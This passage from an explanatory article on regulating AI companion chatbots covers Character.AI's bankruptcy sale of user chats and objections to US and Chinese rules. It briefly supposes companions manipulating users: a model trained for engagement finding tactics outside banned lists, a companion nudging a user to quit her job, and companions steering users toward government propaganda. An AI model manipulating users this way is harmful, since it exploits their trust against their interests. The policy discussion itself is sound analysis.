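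Thirty-nine states, Washington, DC, and the US Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. US bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman only if a sale would violate the company's privacy policy, so users' protection depends heavily on a document that few of them have read.

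If the sale goes through, neither SB 243 nor New York's law will require the new owner to tell users when it changes a character's instructions.

### Objections to regulation

Adults are generally free to spend their time as they like, and some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that their companions had done them a great deal of good. A law that stopped companions from expressing affection would take away what these people value. The American laws leave adults' relationships mostly alone, but under the age rule in SB 1119, an adult whose age the operator has not established may get a companion that can't flirt, remember yesterday's conversation or talk for more than an hour. The autonomy objection is much weaker against disclosure rules, because a user who learns about the tea company's payment can still buy the tea.

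Companies also warn that strict rules would lead them to withdraw useful products. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, a computer industry trade group argued that AB 1064 would discourage companies from offering minors any chatbot at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered even the other bill's language too broad and likely to provoke free speech lawsuits, according to the same report.

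Vague wording is a particular problem in laws against manipulation. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services"), criticise the definitions in China's measures and think the measures should identify vulnerable users partly by their mental state. An unreasonable decision is especially hard to define. If a user leaves a secure job after months of encouragement from a companion, her parents and friends may disagree about whether she was manipulated or finally did what she wanted. Cautious operators might respond to this uncertainty by making companions bland, and less cautious ones would argue that every case is different.

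Legislators can avoid some of this by banning particular acts. It is fairly easy to tell whether a companion asked a child to buy something to keep their relationship going, and much harder to tell whether its praise was out of proportion. SB 1119 contains both kinds of rule. But a list of banned acts goes out of date, and a model trained to keep people talking may find a tactic that isn't on it.

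The most serious objection is that a government that can stop companies from steering users may also steer them itself. The article in China's measures that bans psychological manipulation also bans content that contradicts "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own account. Operators must also use training data that fits those values. XiaoIce was already avoiding political questions in 2016, but such limits are now a legal duty for every companion service in the country. A companion that regularly and gently argued for the Party's view would not obviously break any of these rules unless it led users into decisions that harmed them.

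Requiring disclosure would not give a government this much power over opinions. A law could require operators to tell users whenever a sponsor, an owner or a public official has dictated what a companion should promote or avoid. A government that wanted to use companions for propaganda would have little reason to pass such a law, and might exempt itself if it did.
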